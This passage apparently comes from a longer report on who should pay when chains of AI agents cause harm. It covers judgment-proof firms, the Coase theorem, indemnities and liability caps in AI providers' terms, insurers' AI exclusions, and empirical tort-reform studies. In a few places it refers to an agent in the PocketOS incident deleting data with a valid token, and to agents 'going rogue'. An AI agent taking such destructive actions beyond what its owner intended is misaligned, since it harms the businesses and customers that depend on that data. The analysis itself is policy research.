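New York's taxi owners did something similar. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was hit by a cab whose owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that the companies' underfunding was not enough on its own to make the owner pay. The economists Che and Spier note that taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41% in the 1990s, and that many victims could not collect their awards. The rise alone does not prove that underfunding caused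 the accidents.

A company that runs AI agents could have even fewer assets for a court to seize than a taxi company, which has its cabs. It can rent its model, servers and software by the month and pay out its profits as it earns them.

### Coase's argument that firms will bargain around the rule

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost, they will find the cheapest way to deal with a harm, no matter who is legally liable. Suppose the deployer alone has to pay for the $1,000,000 harm. It can offer the model provider $30,000 to take the $20,000 precaution, which leaves each $10,000 better off. If the provider alone has to pay for the harm, it takes the precaution without being paid to and charges more for the model. The chance of harm is the same in both cases.

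The argument over whether providers or deployers should pay would matter much less if Coase's conditions held in chains of agents. Those conditions hold best between two large companies with lawyers and technical staff, and they fail in three common situations.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that customers can allow for a firm's risk when they decide what to pay, so a firm that endangers only its customers has some reason to be careful even if it is poor. This depends on how well customers understand the risk. It does not protect a stranger such as the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class, who had no contract with anyone in the chain and so could not have paid less to reflect the risk. Firms that bargain without the victim can gain by leaving the liability with whichever of them has the least money. If their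 contract could bind the victim and left only the vendor liable, their joint expected bill would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. Courts do not normally let a contract take away a stranger's claim, so the firms can usually only decide who repays whom.

Small firms mostly accept standard terms. A developer who connects a tool to ChatGPT agrees to OpenAI's terms by "creating an App". This process has no negotiation stage where a three-person vendor could offer OpenAI money for a safer model, or where OpenAI could offer to pay for the vendor's undo period. Competition might improve the standard terms if customers compared liability clauses before choosing a model, but small customers probably rarely do.

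Finally, a firm will not pay for care it cannot observe. A deployer can check whether a tool has an undo period, but it can hardly check whether a provider spent an extra $20,000 on training, so the provider could take the deployer's $30,000 without doing the extra training.

### How an indemnity can remove the reason for care

Suppose the law makes the model provider pay the whole loss, but its contract requires the deployer to reimburse the provider. The table shows how much the provider gains from its $20,000 precaution, before subtracting the cost.

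| Contract | Provider's gain from the precaution |
|---|---|
| No indemnity | $40,000 |
| Deployer repays 40% of the loss | $24,000 |
| Deployer repays everything, at a price that ignores the provider's care | $0 |
| Deployer repays everything, and pays $30,000 extra for a verified precaution | $30,000 |
| Deployer promises to repay everything but has only $100,000 | $36,000 |

A provider with a full indemnity at a fixed price has no reason to spend the $20,000 on its precaution. Even if the deployer takes its own precaution and pays for the vendor's as well, the total cost is $72,000 instead of $52,000. The provider would still have reason to take its precaution if the indemnity covered less than half of the loss.

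A poor deployer's promise to indemnify the provider hardly weakens the provider's incentive to take care, because the provider knows it will not collect. An indemnity from a rich deployer weakens that incentive more, although one from a poor deployer is more likely to bankrupt someone.

### What the providers' contracts say

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The cap covers negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. The terms also exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, which made up most of the potential loss in the PocketOS incident.

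Suppose a deployer spends $60,000 a year on the model. Its claims against the provider are then capped at $60,000, so the provider's precaution saves the provider only $2,400 on those claims. The precaution would be worthwhile for the provider only if the deployer spent more than $500,000 a year. The cap would probably also apply when a deployer has compensated a victim and wants the provider to contribute. That would undo much of the benefit of holding the deployer liable and letting it claim against the provider for a defective model.

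The cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic promises to cover its customers only against claims that their paid use of its services infringed intellectual property, and excludes claims that arise from combining the model with somebody else's technology. Customers must cover Anthropic against third parties' claims related to their inputs or to prohibited uses. Everything an agent does starts from some input, so Anthropic could argue that customers must cover most claims over an agent's actions. Customers owe nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement, but this exception does not mention ordinary carelessness.

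Anthropic and OpenAI both hold customers responsible for what happens on their accounts. Anthropic's terms state that "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account", disclaim responsibility for third-party features, and leave it to the customer to decide when a human should review the output. A version of OpenAI's services agreement has almost the same sentence about accounts, but it also covers activity by the customer's end users. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI promises to indemnify enterprise customers for certain claims over their use or distribution of output.

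Marketplace terms can go further. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for shops that supply it with product listings, cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify it. These terms concern goods, but if a marketplace for agents copied them, the agents' makers would bear nearly all of the cost, even though the marketplace might be better able to remove a dangerous agent.

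The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use such contracts to push liability onto startups that have little ability to test or fix the model. The published terms largely support this complaint. But large customers can negotiate different terms in private, so Cursor's contract with Anthropic may differ from them considerably. The published terms also don't limit what a rental business that never agreed to them could claim from Anthropic.

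### How insurers treat AI agents in 2026

Ordinary business liability policies were written before AI agents existed and often neither include nor exclude them. Insurers now have standard wording to exclude generative AI, which comes from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
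- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a firm's products and completed work.

In July, a lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. The wording had spread widely by September, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping the exclusions narrow.

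General liability policies usually don't treat lost data as property damage, so a company like PocketOS would turn to its cyber insurance. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI led to it. But most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, and an agent can cause a large loss without one by using access its owner gave it. The PocketOS deletion, made with a valid token, is close to such a case.

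Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed, and for failures of one model that hit many organisations at once. The concern behind the second exclusion is well founded, because insurers can spread losses from independent accidents over many customers but can't do so when the accidents all happen together. If a faulty update caused a $1 million loss at each of 1,000 insured deployers, the claims would total $1 billion in the same week.

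Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla AI sell dedicated cover for risks such as false output and poor model performance, but they have few past claims on which to base prices. Some newer firms try to make up for this by inspecting the agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed safety standard for agents, according to a consultant's post, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). In October it launched a certification with the main American accountants' body, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The startup Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026).

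Some insurers are starting to tie cover to audits and monitoring, but there seem to be no public figures for how much a certificate lowers a premium. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

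The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Suppose the tool vendor must insure for the full $1,000,000, the other two firms are careful, and the insurer charges its expected payout. A careless vendor pays a $40,000 premium and a careful one pays $10,000, so the $12,000 precaution saves the vendor $30,000, ten times what it would save without insurance.

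If the insurer cannot see whether the vendor takes the precaution, the vendor pays the same premium either way and stays careless. It would have been careless without insurance too, so insurance does not make harm more likely, and the victim now receives full compensation. But an uninsured vendor with $450,000 would have taken the precaution, because it would cut the vendor's expected liability by $13,500. Full cover at a flat premium would remove that incentive and raise the chance of harm from 1% to 4%. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect.

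Shavell also describes how the premium can weaken a firm's reason to take care by reducing what it has left to lose. With his numbers put in thousands of dollars, someone with $50,000 can spend $2,490 to cut the chance of a $100,000 harm from 15% to 10%. This reduces his expected loss by $2,500, so he does it. If the law makes him buy enough insurance to bring his assets and cover together to about $87,000, the premium leaves him with less than $46,340. The precaution then saves him less than $2,320, so he stops taking it.

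Insurers can check equipment more easily than conduct. For AI agents, this makes the precautions of deployers and tool vendors easier to assess than those of model providers. An insurer's software can test whether an access token has narrow permissions, whether deletions can be undone for a period and whether recent backups exist. A model provider's care lies largely in how it trains and tests its models, which an insurer could judge only with access to the provider's staff and records. A flat premium would weaken the provider's incentive to take care, much as a full indemnity from a rich customer would.

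Poor firms have little reason to insure voluntarily. Nine-tenths of the vendor's premium would cover losses that the vendor could otherwise leave with the victim. The law or a business partner will therefore usually have to require insurance if it is to solve the judgment-proof problem.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on a vendor with $100,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital of just over $400,000 | It must raise money or leave the market | Shuts out careful small firms |
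| Compulsory insurance, priced on observed care | Taking care cuts its premium by $30,000 | Insurers may be unable to check care or unwilling to sell cover |
| A bond guaranteed by another firm | The guarantor has a reason to inspect it | A careful vendor may find no guarantor |
| Void indemnities | Almost none | Helps only with firms that can pay |
| Liability for the partner that chose it | Its precaution is worth $27,000 to that partner | Does not work when agents meet by chance |

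A capital requirement is simple to enforce. But like a large registry deposit, it would exclude the vendor even if all three firms were careful and the vendor could easily afford the $10,000 premium. Shavell finds that an insurance requirement works better than a capital requirement if insurers can observe care, and that either requirement may work better if insurers can't. The case for compulsory insurance is stronger for firms than for individuals, because a firm with a profitable product can borrow to pay the premium.

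A bond resembles insurance, but the guarantor can usually recover its payouts from the vendor, so the vendor's own money stays at risk.

Banning indemnities restores a rich provider's incentive to take care. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes such a ban, as does Colorado's statute for discrimination claims. The provider can still raise its price to cover expected liability, but it has reason to prevent accidents because, at a fixed price, it keeps whatever it saves by doing so. A ban on indemnities alone would still let contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees, so a legislature would have to address caps separately.

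When the firms in a chain have contracts with each other, the most promising remedy is to make a firm that chooses a partner liable for what the partner cannot pay. If the deployer connects to the vendor and must cover the vendor's $900,000 shortfall, a $12,000 precaution by the vendor saves the deployer $27,000. The rule also removes the price advantage that uninsured vendors have when each firm owes only its own share. Shavell compares it to making a general contractor liable for a small company on its project, and notes that it improves care directly only if the contractor can observe how the work is done. Some firms made liable for their partners may move their own assets out of reach. Courts could limit this by making owners pay for companies they deliberately underfunded, and legislatures could adopt the rule Che and Spier favour, which ranks a firm's further borrowing behind accident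 victims' claims.

When agents meet by chance, neither side has chosen the other. A platform could refuse entry to uninsured agents, but nobody checks for insurance on the open web. For victims of operators who are penniless or cannot be found, a compensation fund may be the only source of money. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) lists no-fault schemes, which pay without deciding who was to blame, among the options for harm from AI agents. Such a fund would encourage care only if firms that took precautions paid less into it.

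## Whether liability rules have made people take more care

The rules and remedies compared so far all assume that people take more care when they stand to lose more. Nobody has tested this on AI agents, because no AI liability rule has been in force long enough to measure its effect on product design. Economists have tested it on doctors, chemical plants, makers of medical implants and small borrowers. Many of their results support the assumption, but some suggest that when victims can collect from a rich party, the people around it may become less careful.

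### Why there are no measurements for AI

There seems to be no study that compares AI products before and after a change in liability law. The experiment with mock jurors tested how people divide blame, not whether a firm that expects to be blamed takes more care. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, has been in force for eleven months. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and Colorado's statute takes effect in January 2027 at the earliest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures in each layer of an agentic system.

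Evidence will accumulate, but it will still be hard to tell whether liability rules have made people take more care. Providers usually sell the same model everywhere, so researchers will find few products unaffected by a given rule to compare with the affected ones. Firms also improve their products for reasons other than liability. Railway added its undo period within a week of the PocketOS incident, long before any court could have ordered it to pay.

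For now, the evidence comes from theoretical models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that making the model provider liable makes safety more valuable to the firms, but also lowers their profits and so the amount they can invest in safety. The first effect is larger if investment can prevent most of the cost of accidents. If the provider can pass its liability on to its customers through higher access fees, nobody's investment changes.

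The nearest evidence from software is discouraging. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability. After a cyberattack, a company may bury its investigation's findings so that they cannot be used as evidence of negligence, and other companies then repeat the mistake that led to the attack. In such a case, liability makes the company more careful about its records but possibly not about its systems.

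*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews older research on ordinary products and finds that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on their safety, and can either raise or lower a firm's incentive to innovate. Because these results are mixed, it helps to look at specific changes in the law that resemble the choices for chains of agents.

### Births after states limited joint and several liability

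*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) studied how American doctors responded when states changed their liability rules between 1989 and 2001. In that period, seven states either abolished joint and several liability or made a defendant pay the full damages only if the defendant was at least 50% responsible.

The study uses birth certificates for nearly 2.4 million births to compare births in the same county before and after a legal change. It adjusts for the mother's age and education, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend. As a simplified example, suppose the share of births with complications fell from 27% to 23% in states that changed the rule and from 27% to 26% in states that did not. The estimated effect of the law would be a fall of three percentage points.

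After states limited joint and several liability, the rate of caesarean sections fell by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of about 22%. Complications that doctors can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 3.5 points, or about 13%. Complications that doctors can hardly influence, such as a baby in the breech position, did not change significantly, which suggests that the fall in the others came from doctors' behaviour. The reforms had no measurable effect on newborns' health scores.

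#### Why less liability could mean more care

Limiting joint and several liability reduces what a rich defendant can lose, so one would expect that defendant to take less care. Care did decline when states capped damages for pain and suffering, since caesareans and preventable complications both became more common.

Currie and MacLeod explain the difference by asking whose mistakes a doctor pays for. If a doctor and a nurse both make a mistake, joint and several liability lets the patient collect everything from the hospital that employs the nurse. In other cases the doctor has to pay for the nurse's mistake. The doctor's expected liability is therefore a mixture:

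*H* = *λ* × *H*<sub>own</sub> + (1 − *λ*) × *H*<sub>staff</sub>,

where *H*<sub>own</sub> is the expected liability for the doctor's own errors, *H*<sub>staff</sub> is the expected liability for errors by the hospital's staff, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. More care by the doctor reduces only the first term, so it saves the doctor more when *λ* is high. In the model, limiting joint and several liability raises *λ*. A cap on damages reduces what the doctor pays for an error and leaves *λ* where it was.

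The same thing could happen in a chain of agents. Suppose that whenever the deployer in the running example is careless, a court also finds the rich model provider slightly at fault. If the deployer always paid for the harm its carelessness caused, its $10,000 precaution would save it $20,000 in damages. If victims collected from the provider 60% of the time and the provider never recovered the money from the deployer, the precaution would save the deployer only $8,000, so the deployer would not take it.

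Contribution is supposed to prevent this, so the explanation holds only if contribution often fails in practice. Currie and MacLeod assume that it does but do not measure it.

Caesareans became rarer for a related reason. Doctors earned about twice as much for a caesarean as for an ordinary delivery, so some probably performed caesareans in borderline cases where the operation added risk and did little for the patient. A doctor who bears more of the liability for harm has a reason to perform fewer of these operations.

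#### How far the result carries

The finding on complications is more robust than the one on caesareans. The caesarean result disappears if the calculation omits each state's own trend, and it is not statistically significant if the calculation considers joint and several liability without the other reforms. The complications result holds under both changes. A review, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, describes a separate study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which also found fewer preventable complications after states limited the rule.

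Preventable complications rose by about 2.5 points in the year before courts struck reforms down, but did not change significantly in the year before new reforms began. A doctor who expects a court to strike down a reform has a reason to change behaviour early, because the old rule will then apply even to births that took place while the reform was in force. This timing evidence depends mainly on Illinois and Ohio, whose reforms lasted less than three years.

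Malpractice insurance pays nearly all of the damages doctors owe, and doctors' premiums do not depend on their own record. Currie and MacLeod think that doctors mainly fear the time, distress and loss of reputation that a lawsuit brings. A federal database that hospitals can search records any payment made on a doctor's behalf. No such database exists for deployers of AI agents, so a deployer with good insurance might respond much less to liability than a doctor does.

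Malpractice claims took about six years on average from injury to settlement, but doctors changed their behaviour soon after the law changed. Well before courts have awarded much money under an AI liability rule, researchers may therefore be able to see whether it affects the design of AI systems.

### Accidental deaths

Deaths and injuries from falls, drownings and fires are more like the harms that AI agents cause to strangers than injuries in childbirth are. Lawsuits over such accidents also often involve several defendants. In 1992, about two-thirds of product liability suits in America's largest counties named more than one defendant. Two teams of economists have studied whether fewer people died in such accidents after states changed their liability rules, and they reached different conclusions about joint and several liability.

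Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared accidental deaths, excluding those in car accidents, across all American states from 1981 to 2000. They estimated that a group of reforms, most of which reduced liability, had prevented about 24,000 deaths. Limits on joint and several liability had no significant effect and are not included in that figure.

They suggest that less liability can save lives because many defendants sell things that make people safer, such as medicines and protective equipment. Liability raises the price of these products, so people buy fewer of them. Potential victims may also take more care if they expect less compensation. The first argument would apply to an AI agent that catches errors in prescriptions, but would hardly apply to one that books fitness classes.

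The estimate of 24,000 deaths prevented is fragile. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state its own trend, three of the four reforms that had seemed to save lives no longer had a significant effect. The campaign group Public Citizen attacked an earlier draft as "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). That draft had estimated 14,222 deaths prevented, so the figure grew by about 70% before publication.

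Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, extended the data to 2004, included state trends throughout and left out deaths from drug overdoses, which were rising quickly for reasons unrelated to liability and seldom lead to lawsuits. With these changes, limits on joint and several liability were associated with 2.8% fewer accidental deaths, or 3.4% fewer after allowing for other reforms. The estimates imply that there would have been about 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year if every state had adopted such limits.

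| Reform | Preventable birth complications (Currie and MacLeod) | Accidental deaths (Rubin and Shepherd) | Accidental deaths (Carvell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability limited | Down 13% | No significant effect | Down 3.4% |
| Damages for pain and suffering capped | Up 6% | Down 3.5% | No significant effect |
| Damages reduced by what the victim's insurer paid | No significant effect | Up 4.7% | Up 4.4% |

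Carvell and colleagues make the stronger case on joint and several liability, because their method deals better with trends unrelated to the law. They also found that the reform had no significant effect on car deaths, which other laws mostly govern. Deaths outside hospitals fell by a similar proportion to other deaths, so better treatment of the injured probably doesn't explain the fall. But the fall was statistically significant only among children up to five and people aged 65 and over. It may be largely due to landlords and others taking more care to keep stairs and floors safe, and there was little sign that employers became more careful.

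The effect also grew with time. Deaths were 2.1% lower in the first two years after a reform and 4.6% lower after more than five years. A study of an AI liability rule after only a year or two could therefore miss much of the rule's effect.

#### A reason to find the other culprits

Defenders of joint and several liability argue that it leads rich firms to watch their partners. Carvell and colleagues point to a way that making each party pay only its own share could encourage poor parties to take care. Under that rule, a rich defendant can reduce its bill by showing that somebody else was also to blame, even somebody with no money. The poor party may then have to produce records and appear in court, which takes time and money whatever it owes in damages.

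The tool vendor in the running example has so little money that the prospect of paying damages alone doesn't justify its $12,000 precaution. Suppose the vendor is careless, the other firms are careful, and being dragged into a case would cost the vendor's owners another $300,000 in lost business and working time. At a 4% chance of harm, the vendor would expect to lose $12,000 this way, plus $4,000 in damages. Taking care would cut the total from $16,000 to $4,000, a saving that just covers the precaution. The $300,000 is a generous guess, so this pressure probably changes the decision only in close cases, and it doesn't compensate the victim.

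Rubin and Shepherd note that companies set prices for products such as medicines in a national market, so comparing states cannot measure how national producers respond. This seriously limits how far the findings apply to AI, because a model provider will not retrain its model for one state unless the state is very large, whereas a landlord in Texas can respond to Texan law by mending the stairs. These studies are therefore more informative about deployers, which make local decisions about permissions and backups, than about model providers.

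### Lawsuits against the suppliers of implant materials

The best precedent for holding model providers liable comes from lawsuits over medical implants. In the 1980s a Texas company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. Many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had plenty of money but had not designed or sold the implants. Thousands of women also sued over silicone breast implants, and those lawsuits frightened the suppliers of other materials.

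DuPont won nearly all of its cases, but its defence cost far more than it had earned from the Teflon. It and other large suppliers, including Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, then stopped or restricted sales to companies that made permanent implants. A supplier that earned $50,000 a year from these sales and expected to spend $500,000 a year on lawyers would withdraw even if it never lost a case.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used this sudden rise in suppliers' legal risk as a natural experiment and found a large fall in implant innovation relative to a comparison group. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers, the family of materials that includes Teflon, did not change significantly. The suppliers' liability therefore did the most harm to their customers, the implant makers.

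Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets a supplier of materials or parts for implants leave a lawsuit early, unless the supplier also made or sold the implant or delivered something that did not meet the agreed specifications. The Act does not cover the silicone in breast implants.

After a judgment against the manufacturer, Congress also lets a patient ask the court to bring a negligent supplier back into the case if the other defendants are unlikely to pay the full damages. A patient like Vitek's can therefore turn to the supplier as a last resort, but only if the supplier's own carelessness helped cause the harm. This is nearly the opposite of making the model provider pay first.

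#### Where the parallel with model providers breaks down

A model provider resembles DuPont in that it supplies one general-purpose input to many businesses, often knows little about what they build, and may be the only firm in the chain with enough money to pay damages. An agent builder that lost access to its model would be in much the same position as an implant maker without Teflon.

The comparison between DuPont and a model provider is weakest on who could have prevented the harm. DuPont sold a standard plastic that worked well in frying pans and cables, and the dangerous decision was to use it in jaw implants. A model provider decides how its model behaves when an agent is about to delete a database, and in the running example its precaution prevents more harm than anyone else's. Holding DuPont liable could do little except make it stop supplying implant makers, while holding a model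 provider liable could lead it to train its model better.

Withdrawal would also cost a model provider much more than it cost DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of DuPont's sales, while agents are central to the business of the leading AI companies. These companies would probably raise their prices before leaving the market, as firms do in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. They might still refuse uses that bring in little revenue but could do great harm, such as adjusting the doses of hospital patients.

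Two other groups look more like DuPont: tool vendors that earn little from agents, and companies that publish their models for free. A vendor that sells exchange rates to thousands of businesses, for example, earns a few dollars a month from agents. The vendor can avoid the risk by refusing to supply agent builders, and the company by no longer publishing its model, and either would lose little.

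The implant study also measures innovation, but a fall in innovation helps patients if the missing implants would have failed as Vitek's did, and harms them if those implants would have been safer than the existing ones. The published result does not separate these possibilities, so it gives reason to worry about supply but little evidence about whether liability made people take more care.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examined lawsuits against the leading makers of medical devices. Firms that had been sued introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms that sold the same type of device. The effect did not spread to other types of device, and the firms did not patent less. They apparently continued to invent but became more reluctant to sell the results. If AI firms reacted in the same way, a wave of lawsuits over coding agents would delay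 new coding agents but have little effect on research or on agents that do other work.

### Parent companies and pollution

A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling let economists test whether a subsidiary takes less care when the law protects its parent company's assets.

Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when the 1980 statute on cleaning up hazardous waste made a parent company pay for a subsidiary's site. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form so badly that a court could disregard the separation between the two companies. The ruling gave parents more protection in regions where the courts had been stricter and changed little elsewhere.

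In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel compared the subsidiaries' plants in the two kinds of region. After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. These plants spent less on reducing pollution, but they did not produce more, and companies did not move production between plants. Sussman's comments on the study (*Discussion*, 2019) report that efforts to cut pollution in the production process fell by 15% to 17%.

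Subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts accounted for most of the increase. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof parties predicts this, because a parent's protection matters most when the subsidiary cannot pay for the clean-up.

The effect on real plants was smaller than in the earlier example, where the company had a subsidiary with $50,000 and dropped its precaution altogether. The plants polluted somewhat more but kept their controls, probably because regulators still limited emissions and most subsidiaries still had something to lose. An AI deployer faces fewer rules of that kind, and its subsidiary may have less to lose than one that owns a factory. The effect could therefore be larger for AI agents, although no study has measured it.

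The emissions in this study were a routine by-product that a plant could measure and reduce with known equipment. Harm from an AI agent is usually an accident, and the company may not know which precaution would prevent it. Making a parent company liable would give it a reason to prevent such accidents, but not the knowledge of how to do so.

### Group loans and group charges

Mutual surety has been tested better than any of the other rules because researchers could assign it at random. Many lenders that make small loans to poor people require them to borrow in groups. If one member fails to repay, the others must pay or lose access to credit. Lenders hope that neighbours will keep out unreliable members and press the rest to repay, much as a tithing was supposed to.

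Giné and Karlan, in *Group versus Individual Liability*, ran two randomised trials with a lender in the Philippines. In the first, the bank removed group liability from randomly chosen existing groups. In the second, it randomly assigned newly served villages to group or individual loans. Borrowers still met every week in both trials, so the trials isolated the effect of having to cover other members' debts.

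Defaults did not rise when group liability ended. After three years, the groups without it were larger than those that kept it. They were also 13.7 percentage points less likely to dissolve, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials. That was a 37% reduction, which implies that more than a third of the groups that kept group liability broke up. People evidently disliked being liable for their neighbours' debts, and the bank gained nothing from requiring it.

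In the new areas, the bank's staff were less willing to open groups whose members had only individual liability, even though defaults had not risen there either. The lending programme grew more slowly as a result. Managers of a platform that dropped mutual surety among its vendors might be similarly cautious, even if defaults did not rise.

*The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) tested group and individual loans for women in rural Mongolian villages. Access to group loans led more women to start businesses and raised their households' food consumption, but not their income. Individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. An earlier version, *Group Lending or Individual Lending?* (2011), found that women offered group loans became 10% more likely to own a business than women in villages without the programme. These outcomes measure whether the loans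 helped borrowers, so they do not contradict the Philippine result on default, but they suggest that group liability can bring benefits that a lender's accounts would not show.

In the Philippine trials, the bank knew who had missed a payment, so it could refuse that person another loan without punishing anyone else. The trials therefore could not test group liability where an outsider sees only the total harm. Group liability should matter more in that situation, which is the usual one with a long chain of agents.

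#### Charging everyone for the total in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have tested Segerson's group charge, described earlier. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), participants played firms that pollute the same water. Each chose how much to emit, then paid a tax that depended on the group's total pollution.

When the participants could not talk to each other, total emissions came close to the level that was best for society, even though the rule requires no tracing. But individual choices varied, and some of the gain was lost because the wrong firms cut emissions. Changing the pollution level at which the tax began made this problem worse but left average emissions the same.

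Firms that can talk to each other may take too much care. Suppose each of the three firms in the running example owes $1,000,000 if the harm occurs, and one of them could avoid a further $10,000 of expected harm by spending $25,000. Society would lose $15,000 if it did. The firm would refuse to do this alone, because it would save only $10,000 in expected charges. But the three firms together would save $30,000, so they would agree to share the cost. A smaller charge can prevent this. In some experiments, groups that could talk at no cost came close to the best level of pollution when each member paid only an equal share of the charge.

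Differences between the firms add another difficulty. *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* (Suter, Vossler and Poe, 2009) compared groups of similar polluters with groups of dissimilar ones and reported some results that were "not attractive". It concluded that existing theory leaves out important strategic behaviour and concern for others. A chain of agents is a very dissimilar group, since it may include a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and a vendor with $100,000.

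The participants in these experiments played for small sums, knew the rules, and made similar decisions many times. They could not go bankrupt, hide an accident or bribe a victim. In other laboratory experiments, described earlier, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard found that group liability could encourage harmful acts. So a group charge can work as Segerson intended under good conditions, but nobody has shown that it would work among companies advised by lawyers.

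### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The studies agree most about what happens when injurers can pay less for harm they caused. Chemical plants spent less on pollution control once the law protected their parent companies. Accidental deaths rose in both national studies when states let injurers deduct what the victim's own insurer had paid. Liability therefore does seem to make people take somewhat more care, but the effects are moderate, with most of the measured changes between 3% and 13%. In the running example, a better rule can have a much larger effect than any in the field data, cutting the chance of harm from 10% to 1%, because each firm either takes its precaution or skips it.

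The sharpest disagreement is over whether the law should hold a richer party liable for harm that another party caused. The pollution study suggests that it should, since plants polluted more when victims could no longer hold the parent company liable. The studies of births and accidental deaths suggest the opposite, since people took more care when the richer defendant's liability fell. The richer party's degree of control may explain the difference. A parent company can order its subsidiary to buy a filter, whereas an American hospital often has limited power over doctors who are not its employees. If so, the effect in a chain of AI agents would depend on whether the solvent firm can refuse the others access or change their settings. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

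The evidence on damages caps also conflicts. Caps were associated with more complications at birth, but with fewer accidental deaths in one national study and no change in the other. The findings differ partly because liability affects how much firms sell as well as how carefully they work, and most of the studies measure only one of these effects. A law can make each implant or agent safer and still leave people worse off if useful products disappear.

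Group liability appears to have worked much better in the laboratory than in the Philippine trials. The laboratory participants faced a charge that rose with every unit of pollution, and nobody could see who had caused the pollution. The Philippine bank could see each borrower's payments and had other ways to make people repay. Group liability may therefore add little where good logs already show whose agent did what.
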